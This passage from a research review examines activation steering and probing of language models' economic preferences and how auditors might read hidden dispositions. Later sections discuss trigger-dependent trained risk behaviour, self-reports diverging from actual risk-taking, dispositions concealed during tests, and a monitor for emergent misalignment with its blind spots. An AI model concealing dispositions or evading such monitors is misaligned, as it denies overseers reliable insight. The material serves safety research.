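### Four directions, three games

To test transfer, the researchers built four directions in Gemma. One came from large bets on the slot machine, one from risky choices in the investment game, and one from spinning the wheel instead of stopping. They distilled the fourth from the other three. Before running the test, they used the angles between directions to predict whether each would raise or lower risk-taking in each game.

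| Direction built from | Slot-machine bets | Risky investments | Wheel spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine bets | Up, as predicted | Down, as predicted | Up, not counted |
| Risky investments | Down, as predicted | Up, as predicted | No clear effect |
| Wheel spins | Up, not counted | Up, as predicted | No clear effect |
| All three | Down, as predicted | Up, as predicted | No clear effect |

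The two uncounted combinations involve nearly perpendicular directions, so the researchers marked those predictions as low-confidence beforehand. Seven of the other ten moved as predicted, one short of the pass mark of eight. All three failures were on the wheel. The researchers point out that Gemma already spun in 82% of rounds, so it had little room to spin more. That can't fully explain the failures, because the slot-machine direction did raise the number of spins.

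The score of seven is also a poor measure of whether Gemma has a general attitude to risk. Two of the seven successes come from testing a direction on the game it came from. In three others, the researchers correctly predicted that a direction that increases risk-taking in one task would reduce it in another. For example, the direction for larger slot-machine bets made Gemma choose risky investments less often. These results support the geometry, but a general appetite for risk would increase both betting and risky investment.

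The investment game helps explain the reversal. In it, the directions for staking more money and for choosing riskier options are largely opposed (cosine similarity −0.67). Gemma seems to stake more when it picks a safer gamble. The directions for bet size alone agree much better across the three games, with similarities of 0.43 to 0.67. They could represent boldness or large numbers, which accounted for most of the effect in Kocielnik and colleagues' instruction-based directions.

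Llama's results are weaker. Its slot-machine direction raised slot-machine bets, but the directions from the other two games had the opposite of the intended effect on risk-taking, even in the games they came from.

Behaviour can be more consistent than this. Sun and colleagues found that most of their models kept a stable ranking from cautious to bold across three tasks, and they take this as a sign of a general risk disposition inside each model. However, how sharply a model adjusted its choices to the danger it perceived varied between tasks. A stable ranking also doesn't require a shared direction, because training could make a model cautious in each task through a separate mechanism.

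### How reliable is steering in general?

Problems with transfer also occur outside gambling. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviours on two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each input, they measured how much the model's preference for the target answer changed with steering strength.

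For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. One of these behaviours was a preference for smaller rewards sooner, which is close to impatience. The average effect can still be positive in such cases. If steering adds 3 points on half of the inputs and subtracts 1 on the rest, the average gain is 1 point. Many of the economic experiments can't detect such a split, because they sample one prompt many times or report only averages.

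Tan and colleagues also found that some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A" and others when it was "B", even though the training examples were balanced.

They then kept the same vector but added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer before mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the effects were weaker on average. The vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. A direction from a game in which a model shares half may therefore work less well in one where it shares nothing.

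Each pair of contrasting examples gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the difference vectors point in similar directions. If they scatter, their average may represent none of them well, so part of the problem can be detected before any steering takes place. The researchers also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven helped on average but often had the opposite effect on single inputs, and different prompt types often gave vectors pointing in different directions for the same behaviour. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) suggests that a straight line is too simple a description of many behaviours.

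More recent work tests vectors on tasks that differ more from the ones they came from. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles with the method that Sun and Zhang adapted for altruism. They derived the vectors from answers to short questions and used them to steer summaries and emails written by Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Many effects changed considerably. Vectors for writing in the second person or adding headers lost much of their effect, while the vector for tweet style became more effective.

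Some of that change may come from the scoring, since one AI judge rated the short answers and a different one rated the summaries and emails. Subbiah and colleagues also added two style vectors at once, which lowered the expression of each style by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. Making a model both more patient and more generous may therefore take more than adding two vectors that work separately.

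Researchers also cannot rely on the angle between two directions to predict whether one will work in the other's task. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors that make models more likely to acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one dataset worked on others even though it did not point the same way as their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from different datasets were moderately similar, but steering had no effect. As with the Gemma-3 12B vectors, Gemma's slot-machine and wheel directions transferred without being aligned: they are almost perpendicular, but each raised risk-taking in the other game.

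Testing on new topics is more informative than testing on new prompts of the same kind. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers, deleted the probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what remained. The second probe was nearly as accurate as the first on new tasks from familiar topics, but much less accurate than the first on topics missing from its training data. Several directions can therefore predict preferences about equally well until the topic changes. The second direction still tracked the model's preferences under different personas almost as well as the first, so a direction that transfers poorly to new topics can transfer well across personas.

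### Moving a direction to another model

A vector from one model usually can't be added to another, because their activations have different lengths and their coordinates mean different things. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) get around this by learning a map from a small model's activations to a larger one's:

h_large ≈ A·h_small + p

where A is a matrix and p is a constant vector. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so p cancels out when the map is applied to both, and the vector v becomes A·v in the larger model. The theory behind the map assumes that both models have the same tokenizer and similar training data.

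Bello and colleagues moved steering vectors from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B in this way. In one example, a vector for talking about dogs made the larger model continue an unrelated newspaper passage with a story about a dog-catcher. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar result with a different map, based on the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter version.

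Transfer between model families is harder to establish. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. The models then often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Within each model, subtracting a difference-of-means direction removed code from between 21 and 51 of the 115 answers. Random directions of the same length did almost nothing in three of the four models.

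Syed then mapped each direction into the other models. In 6 of the 12 pairs, the mapped direction removed code from 13 to 46 answers, but random or perpendicular directions did about as well. The effect therefore probably comes from disturbing the receiving model rather than from anything specific that the map carried over.

Tan and colleagues found a weaker kind of agreement between models. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. If the same holds for economic preferences, a researcher could use a small model to choose which preferences to study in a larger one, then build new directions for the larger model.

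### Transfer by distance

For economic preferences, most successful transfers are to another task about the same preference. There is little evidence of transfer beyond that, and none of transfer between models. The effect sizes below aren't comparable because the experiments used different models and steering strengths.

| Distance | Preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Generosity | Cook and colleagues: a vector from a currency trade moved offers in the plain dictator game |
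| Rewording | Risk | Lee and colleagues: added instructions changed the effect on Gemma's bets by +31% or −39% |
| Rewording | Patience | Rios-Sialer and colleagues: a probe trained without time words also read options with them; no steering test |
| Another game | Generosity | *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*: a dictator-game vector raised and lowered trust-game investment |
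| Another game | Generosity | Sun and Zhang: a vector from moral dilemmas raised dictator-game gifts but barely lowered them |
| Another game | Risk | Lee and colleagues: seven of ten predictions held in Gemma, some of them reversals |
| Another game | Risk | Kocielnik and colleagues: directions from descriptions of risk-takers didn't change play |
| Another game | Risk | Zhu and colleagues: the method worked on everyday risk ratings, but with a vector from another layer |
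| Another game | Patience | Mráz and Shenk: a vector from written options changed choices about money in both directions |
| Another kind of preference | Generosity to risk or patience | *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*: plots only, no effect sizes |
| Another kind of preference | Risk to patience | Leng and Nguyen: steering towards risk made models more patient |
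| Another kind of preference | Risk to patience | Cook and colleagues: an effect in Phi 4, none in Gemma 3 |
| Another kind of preference | Risk to generosity | Leng and Nguyen: weak, and different between models |
| Another kind of preference | Patience to risk or generosity | No test |
| Sequential or open-ended task | Generosity | No test |
| Sequential or open-ended task | Risk | No test over whole games; Lee and colleagues steered single bets |
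| Sequential or open-ended task | Patience | Cook and colleagues: no consistent effect in a job search |
| Sequential or open-ended task | Patience | Rios-Sialer and colleagues: open-ended advice shifted towards the short or long term |
| Sequential or open-ended task | Patience | Mráz and Shenk: travel plans improved at moderate strengths; no random comparison |
| Another model | Generosity | No test |
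| Another model | Risk | No test |
| Another model | Patience | No test |

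## If a direction changes choices, does the model normally use it?

A model whose choices change when it is steered along a direction may not use that direction on ordinary prompts. There are some signs of this. In Lee and colleagues' gambling games, steering along the direction that predicted the bets had no clear effect on them, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read patience best at one layer but steer it best at others. To find out whether a model normally uses a direction, researchers need to keep the activations' projection onto it within the natural range and measure how much of an ordinary difference in behaviour depends on it.

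### What a large push can do

Steering vectors for preferences are often large, as in Sun and Zhang's altruism experiment. Adding a large vector could change choices through a pathway that ordinary prompts never activate.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the size of effective steering vectors with the changes that prompts cause. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the change a prompt typically causes at the steered layer in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors the size of a typical prompt-caused change had very little effect. Replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt that demonstrated the task also had very little effect, which suggests that the models normally pick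 up the task at other layers. The researchers chose settings where steering was strong, and neither task involves a preference, so we can't infer from these ratios how oversized a typical generosity vector is.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. This is because prompts are countable and activation space is continuous, so nearly every point in that space is unreachable, including points extremely close to natural ones. The proof therefore applies to a tiny, harmless push as much as to a huge one, and it doesn't show that a particular push takes the model far from its natural activations.

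*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that edits using difference-of-means, sparse autoencoders or learned subspaces all move activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But if the edit activates a hidden pathway, the result is misleading, because the model may behave exactly as the researcher predicted while using a pathway it doesn't normally use. Researchers can stay closer to natural activations by steering along the curved surface they lie on, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

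A steering effect may not identify a single direction either. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) used different methods to build two vectors for each of five traits, such as politeness. The two vectors often pointed in quite different directions but had similar effects. For sentiment in Llama, they even pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54. Many vectors may have the same effect, but it may also be that neither vector changed sentiment much, since the two were compared with each other and not with the unsteered model.

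### Installation, removal and rescue

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) separates four claims about a feature or direction. Association means it tracks a concept, and control means steering it changes behaviour. Sufficiency means its natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour, and use means the model's own computation depends on it.

Their tests of sufficiency and use need pairs of matched inputs. The behaviour is more common on the target input c₁ than on the comparison input c₀, and the feature takes the values Z₁ and Z₀ on them. Let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when the researcher sets the feature to z. The natural contrast, averaged over pairs, is

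Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal does the reverse:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Removal here means replacement with a contrasting value, not deletion.

Downstream rescue starts with an edit at an earlier point in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher leaves that edit in place, restores the feature to its natural value later in the model, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. If Y_U is the behaviour after the early edit and Y_UR the behaviour after restoration,

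rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

Che and Li measure sufficiency by the effect of installation, and use by the effect of removal or rescue, whichever is larger. They take the larger effect because each test can miss real use. If two components carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, although restoring one brings the behaviour back. If the model needs both, restoring only one may not help, although removing one has a large effect.

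The Llama 3.1 8B results show how the scores are calculated. The behaviour was declining to answer a factual question for lack of knowledge, and the direction was a difference of means between unfamiliar and familiar films, cities, songs and basketball players. Llama declined to answer 120 of 400 questions about familiar names and 299 of 400 about unfamiliar ones, a contrast of 179. Installing the unfamiliar value raised the count for familiar names from 120 to 280, so the installation score is 160/179, or 0.89. Removal lowered the count for unfamiliar names only from 299 to 287, so the removal score is 12/179, or 0.07. For rescue, the early edit lowered the count for unfamiliar names from 299 to 249 and restoration raised it to 262, so the score is 13/50, or 0.26.

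The direction's natural value is therefore almost enough to make Llama decline, but Llama hardly depends on it at that token and layer. Other tokens or layers may carry the same information.

### A feature that steers without carrying the behaviour

Che and Li's main case is a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that an earlier study had linked to unfamiliar names. The feature passes the usual tests, because it separates familiar from unfamiliar names fairly well and the published steering method raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%.

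The researchers then set the feature to chosen values at a single token. Setting it to the 95th percentile of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to about 118, the value that the published steering reaches, raised the share by 12 points, but the feature never went above 32 on ordinary prompts.

A second feature, for familiar names, failed a similar test. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name rather than a rare alias. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none.

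These are the fractions for everything Che and Li tested with matched pairs:

| Feature or direction | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Unfamiliarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Unfamiliarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unfamiliar-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
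| Familiar-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |

The 147 grammar features, which help a very small model choose between "is" and "are", do well on all three tests. But the result depends on how the researchers write the values into the model. A second procedure matched the requested feature values more exactly, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the autoencoder's output, so an edit that matches the feature values more closely can still reproduce the model's computation less accurately.

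The effect of removing a direction also depends on how many tokens and layers it is removed from. As a check, the researchers set the activation along a direction for refusing instructions to its average value on refusals, which raised refusals by 29 points. Removing the direction at one token and layer lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. A model may therefore still use a direction even if removing it in one place has little effect.

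None of these representations is a preference. Grammatical number has two values and one correct answer, while a gift can depend on need, fairness, habit and the wording of the request. The grammar result shows that the tests work, but it doesn't predict what they would find for generosity.

### The same measure for generosity

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* doesn't report these fractions, but its patching experiment copies feature values between matched prompts, as Che and Li's tests do. Its published averages are enough for a rough calculation of removal, which divides each fall in giving under the generous prompt by the natural contrast of 27.0 points (49.1 − 22.1):

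| Features patched | Fall in giving | Fraction of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| "System 2" features | 10.3 points | 10.3/27.0 = 38% |
| "System 1" features | 1.0 points | 1.0/27.0 = 4% |
| Random unclassified features | 0.6 points | 0.6/27.0 = 2% |

The 38% is better evidence of use than any steering result for generosity, because the feature values come from real prompts. But it has no confidence interval and comes from a single pair of prompts, which the researchers had also used to select the features. (Che and Li, by contrast, tested the grammar features on new nouns, because the published test sentences reused the vocabulary that had helped identify the features.) The paper also gives no exact figures for installation and has no rescue test.

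The fraction could understate how much the model uses these features if other features can take over for them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that respond to a single word and measured how far the model's score for that word fell. The size of the drop depended on which family of autoencoders the features came from. With one family, the word returned to within twice its original rank at least 96% of the time. The altruism study used a different autoencoder, so we don't know how redundant its features are.

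The fraction could also overstate the role of generosity, because some of the patched features may just help produce the answer "50" or "0". Cho and colleagues found that deleting features for numbers did more damage than deleting features for any other common category of word.

Finally, the contrast comes from an instruction, and mostly from the word "selfish". The 38% is the share of the response to that word that passes through these features, so it doesn't explain how Llama arrives at its usual gift.

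### Other reasons a gift might change

A generosity vector might just push the model towards larger numbers. Every version of the dictator prompt in the altruism study asks for the amount the other player gets, so a more generous answer is always a larger number. The study's placebo test is a weak check on this, because it uses puzzles with only one right answer. A better test would ask how much the model keeps, since a generosity vector should then lower the number. A vector that just pushes the model towards "50" would still look generous, so the recipient should also start with some money. If the recipient already has $40, dividing $100 so that both end up equal means giving $30 and keeping $70.

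The vector could instead represent the meaning of the persona word. To test this, researchers could put "generous" somewhere irrelevant, such as a statement that a generous donor paid for the experiment. If the projection rises as much as it does for "You are a generous decision maker", the vector tracks the word. Building the direction from the model's own choices, as Lee and colleagues did with bets, avoids persona words.

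Recognition of a textbook game is harder to rule out. The model may have learned that fair players in this game give half, and the vector may make it retrieve that answer. Cook and colleagues' vector had much less effect when the game was disguised as a currency trade, which fits this explanation, but the disguise also changed what giving means. A better disguise would keep the sacrifice in a situation that isn't a game, such as deciding how much of a free Saturday to spend helping a neighbour move house.

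Strong edits can also damage the model, which may change how much it gives. The standard control is to make the same edit with a random direction. In two experiments, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction for a behaviour it calls derailing and deleted it at all 80 layers of a model. The behaviour fell from 21 to 9 of 50 answers in one experiment and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Deleting a random direction preserved the behaviour, even though it changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers each time.

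Activations usually have only a small component along a random direction, so deleting it is a much smaller edit than deleting the direction being tested. Che and Li matched their random feature sets to the grammar features in number and in how often they were active. Editing the random sets changed the gap between the verbs' scores by at most 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.3, although the edit to the grammar features was only about twice as large. For steering, the control vectors should have some structure of their own. Shih and colleagues found that Qwen responded to several structured vectors of the same length as the one for its task, while Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task.

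The last alternative explanation is that the model is playing a role. The prompt "You are a selfish decision maker" assigns it a character, and a model could play misers and philanthropists equally well without being inclined toward selfishness or generosity itself. Researchers could avoid this by changing the facts about the recipient instead of describing the chooser. For example, a model may give more to someone who has just lost a job than to someone who has just won a lottery. If a generosity direction accounts for part of that difference, the model is using it without being told to be generous.

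### Knowing what generosity is

A language model needs a concept of generosity to predict the next sentence in a story about a miser, but it could have that concept and still give no money away itself. A model is disposed to give if something inside it raises the amount it gives across many situations, including ones where nobody mentions generosity. The same direction might both represent the concept and produce the disposition, but steering can't establish that, because activating the concept strongly enough may make the model write what a generous character would write.

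Stronger evidence would show the model calculating with the edited value. Shih and colleagues found this in a much simpler task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a hidden yes-or-no value through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then flipped the model's internal representation of the value without changing the written text. In cases where the original and flipped values led to different answers, the model applied the next move to the flipped value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. With equally complex edits in random directions, it did so about 2% of the time. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit had altered an input to the calculation and not just its result.

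A similar test is possible for generosity. Suppose a model values its own payoff plus w times the other player's, and each dollar it gives up becomes m dollars for the other player. Giving a dollar changes its utility by wm − 1, so it should give only if m is above 1/w. This threshold is about 3.3 when w is 0.3 and about 1.7 when w is 0.6. An edit that raises w from 0.3 to 0.6 should therefore make the model give when m is 2, but not change its choice when m is 1 or 4. A vector that favours giving regardless of m would also increase gifts when m is 1.

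### When patching creates its own pathway

Patching can mislead even when every value comes from a natural input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, and only the third number contributes to it. The first number varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is always zero, although it could affect the output if it changed.

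Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the projection by 4/√2. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the original (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is what we would see if the direction carried the input. But the patch left the third number unchanged. It used the difference in the first number to make the second nonzero, which no ordinary input does.

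Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, on sentences where it must work out which of two people received something. Patching one direction inside a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the entire block slightly strengthened it.

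Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such results as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that good directions also fail the test. In the tiny network, they take the direction of the third number, (0, 0, 1), and remove the part that has no effect on the output. Patching along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, but they don't rescale the shortened vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires. With rescaling, it gives 5, but so does the misleading direction. Their objection has some merit, because the test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network with or without rescaling.

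The GPT-2 patch changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which the paper describes as a failure to find anything. The result for the entire block is harder to dismiss, because patching the whole block should have had an effect if it carried the information.

Both sides' examples involve numbers inside a component that the rest of the model can bypass. The residual stream is less exposed to this problem because every earlier update at a token position has to pass through it. When Makelov and colleagues patched a direction there, removing the disconnected part only reduced the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Most preference experiments edit the residual stream, so this objection is a smaller problem for them than the size of their steering vectors. Che and Li caution that natural values for individual features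 can still combine into an activation that no prompt produces.

### Tests for a preference study

A study that claims a model normally uses a generosity direction should report:

1. The range of projections on ordinary prompts, and how far each steering strength goes beyond it.
2. Installation, removal and rescue on new prompts where the recipient's situation changes the gift and no persona does.
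3. Removal at one token and layer, and across all of them, since the model may keep the information in several places.
4. The same edits with other structured directions that change the activations by as much.
5. Results when the model states what it keeps, when an equal split isn't $50, and when the choice doesn't resemble a textbook game.
6. The effect of the edit at several rates of exchange between the model's money and the recipient's.

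For risk, the sixth test would vary the odds and payoffs, and for patience the delay and the interest rate. All of these measurements need a lot of data. With 148 pairs, the 95% interval for installing Che and Li's unfamiliar-name feature ran from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature might account for anywhere from none of the behaviour to about a third of it. The interval for the Llama direction, with 400 pairs, was 0.84 to 0.95.

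## Can reading these directions reveal a model's dispositions?

If a direction tracks generosity, an auditor could read it without changing the model. The auditor would run the model on a set of prompts, project its activations onto the direction, and compare the result with a baseline to predict how much the model will give in untested situations. This might reveal a tendency that rarely affects behaviour, or one that the model conceals during tests.

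As an invented example, suppose three versions of a model give $10, $30 and $50 in a dictator game, and their average projections are 2, 4 and 6. A straight line fits these points:

gift = 10 × projection − 10

A fourth version has an average projection of 5, so the auditor predicts a gift of $40. To test for a disposition, the auditor would also have to predict the fourth version's choices in tasks that weren't used to build the direction or fit the line.

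### From the name of a trait to a reading

Much of this work uses a method from *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (a different group from the Chen and colleagues who steered Gemma's investment choices). Their automated pipeline needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description. It uses these to generate the contrasting instructions, then builds a vector as Sun and Zhang later did for altruism.

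Chen, Arditi and colleagues used the vectors to track how prompts and fine-tuning change a model's personality. They also projected training data onto the vectors to find examples likely to cause unwanted changes. In a technique called preventive steering, they added the vector for an unwanted trait during training, so that training shifted the weights less toward that trait. They studied traits including sycophancy, hallucination and "evil", but no economic preferences.

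*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits include "patient" and "risk-averse", but "patient" describes a schoolteacher and "risk-averse" describes a clinician. One question for eliciting patience comes from a child who isn't sure whether 30 is bigger than 13. A vector built from the answers would probably represent kindness to a confused pupil, and there is little reason to expect it to predict whether a model would wait a year for a larger payment. An auditor therefore needs to know which contrast produced a direction as well as its name.

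Strong steering along a direction isn't evidence that the model has the trait, either. Zeng and colleagues had an AI judge rate each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models rarely showed by default, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. Traits they already showed, such as being goal-oriented, barely increased, partly because a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points.

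The timing of the reading also matters. Sun and Zhang averaged the projection over all the tokens of the model's response. That response states how much the model will give, so the projection reflects a choice already made. Lee and colleagues took their readings before each bet, but these readings predicted the bets only modestly.

### Choosing a baseline

A projection has no natural zero, and its scale differs between models. The typical length of an activation varies by a factor of about 80 across the four models in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). An auditor who compared raw projections across these models would mostly be comparing activation lengths.

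It is easier to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in a model's pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, which supports using the same direction for both versions. A model therefore has directions for traits long before anyone trains it to be an assistant, so an auditor who finds a direction learns little about which traits the assistant will show.

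Fine-tuning also shifts activations in ways unrelated to the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues took 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained towards a different trait, and measured how their activations on 50 neutral prompts had shifted from the original model's. About half the length of each shift lay along one direction shared by all 24. Every pair of shifts pointed partly the same way, even when the two traits involved opposite behaviour.

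A made-up two-dimensional example shows how this could mislead an auditor. Suppose training for generosity shifts the activations by (3, 2) and training for selfishness shifts them by (3, −2). If the auditor's generosity direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projections onto it rise by 3.4 and 0.2, so the selfish model looks slightly more generous than it did before training. Subtracting the average shift, (3, 0), gives changes of 1.6 and −1.6, which have the right signs. A group of models given similar training on unrelated material is therefore a better baseline than the original model.

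### Models with a known disposition

Researchers can test an audit on models they have given a known disposition. Betley, Bao and colleagues did this for risk in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by fine-tuning models on choices between a risky and a safe option, where the risky one was always the right answer. The training data never labelled the options as risky or safe, but the models described themselves as risk-taking afterwards.

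In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used this task to find out what such training changes inside Gemma 3 12B. As in *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness*, training a single layer was enough, and the change amounted to adding one constant vector. The vector lay along nearly the same line when the model read a training example as when it read an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

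For the model trained to choose safe options, the researchers used the logit lens to see which tokens this vector promotes. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and "reductions", along with the unrelated word "clarinet". An auditor with the original and trained versions could have guessed from this list that the training concerned caution, without seeing the training data or offering the model a gamble. This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal a risk disposition. But the researchers knew which layer they had trained, whereas ordinary training changes every layer and teaches many things at once. The words were also less informative at layers where the training worked less well.

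A disposition that depends on a trigger would be harder to find. The same researchers trained Gemma to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. A constant vector was enough to produce even this behaviour. They suggest, with some preliminary evidence, that the vector makes the model attend to the trigger when it is present. If they are right, an auditor who projects activations onto a risk direction might find nothing unusual on prompts without the trigger.

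*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single steering vector can also reproduce a fine-tuned model's description of its own trained behaviour. A self-description can therefore be as easy to change as the behaviour itself, so auditors may not be able to rely on asking the model, even though Betley, Bao and colleagues' results might suggest that approach.

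A model's reported and actual risk-taking can also change independently. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions that change what models report about risk are nearly perpendicular to those that change how much risk they take. When the researchers added one of each with opposite signs, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

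These results seem to conflict, because training on choices changed self-descriptions in one study, but directions built from choices hardly changed them in the other. One possible explanation is that the choices were more varied in the first study. Betley, Bao and colleagues' training data covered many scenarios, whereas each of Kocielnik and colleagues' choice-based directions came from a single game and kept only 7% of its effect on behaviour in the other game. If this explanation is right, an auditor should build a risk direction from many kinds of choices.

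### Detecting a change during training

Nghiem and colleagues built the closest thing to a working audit, a monitor meant to detect emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used difference-of-means directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence.

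Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each direction since the start of training. They used a regression to predict from these shifts how often the model would give misaligned answers, fitting it on four training datasets and testing it on three others, including one of risky financial advice. This monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones.

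Most of the movement across the seven directions was along one axis, with harmlessness and helpfulness falling as power-seeking rose, but harmless training could also move a model along it. Two Llama runs had moved about equally far along this axis when one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%, but the full set of seven readings distinguished them. An auditor of economic preferences might likewise need readings for politeness, large numbers and the expected behaviour of others, as well as for generosity.

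The error rates may not hold for other models. The 468 test checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so many are near-duplicates. The researchers also warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for a new architecture or training method. The monitor's advantage is that it predicts behaviour from neutral prompts. However, it detects general misalignment and has no direction for risk attitude, even though the test data included risky financial advice.

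### How many alarms would be right?

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when the disposition is rare. Suppose 1% of models have some disposition, and a probe detects 90% of those models but also raises an alarm on 5% of the others. Among 10,000 models, 100 have the disposition and 9,900 don't. The probe correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900, so the share of alarms that are right is

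90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The share of a monitor's alarms that are right depends heavily on how common dangerous checkpoints are. When Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous, and about 98% of the alarms were right. If only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about 33% of the alarms would be right.

A second test of a different kind would reduce the false alarms. If the auditor gives the 585 flagged models a behavioural test with the same error rates as the probe, and the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, it would flag 81 of the 90 models that have the disposition and about 25 of the 495 that don't. About 77% of the models flagged by both tests would then have the disposition. However, the two tests together would miss 19 of the 100 models that have it, compared with 10 for the probe alone.

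The improvement depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If both use dictator games, a model that has learned to give half in that game could appear generous on both, even if it isn't generous in other tasks. It would be better to combine a direction built from one kind of task with a behavioural test on another.

Many preferences are also matters of degree. Every model has some level of generosity, so an auditor has to choose a threshold or predict an amount. Setting the threshold at a very high projection would reduce false alarms but miss more models.

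### What developers look for

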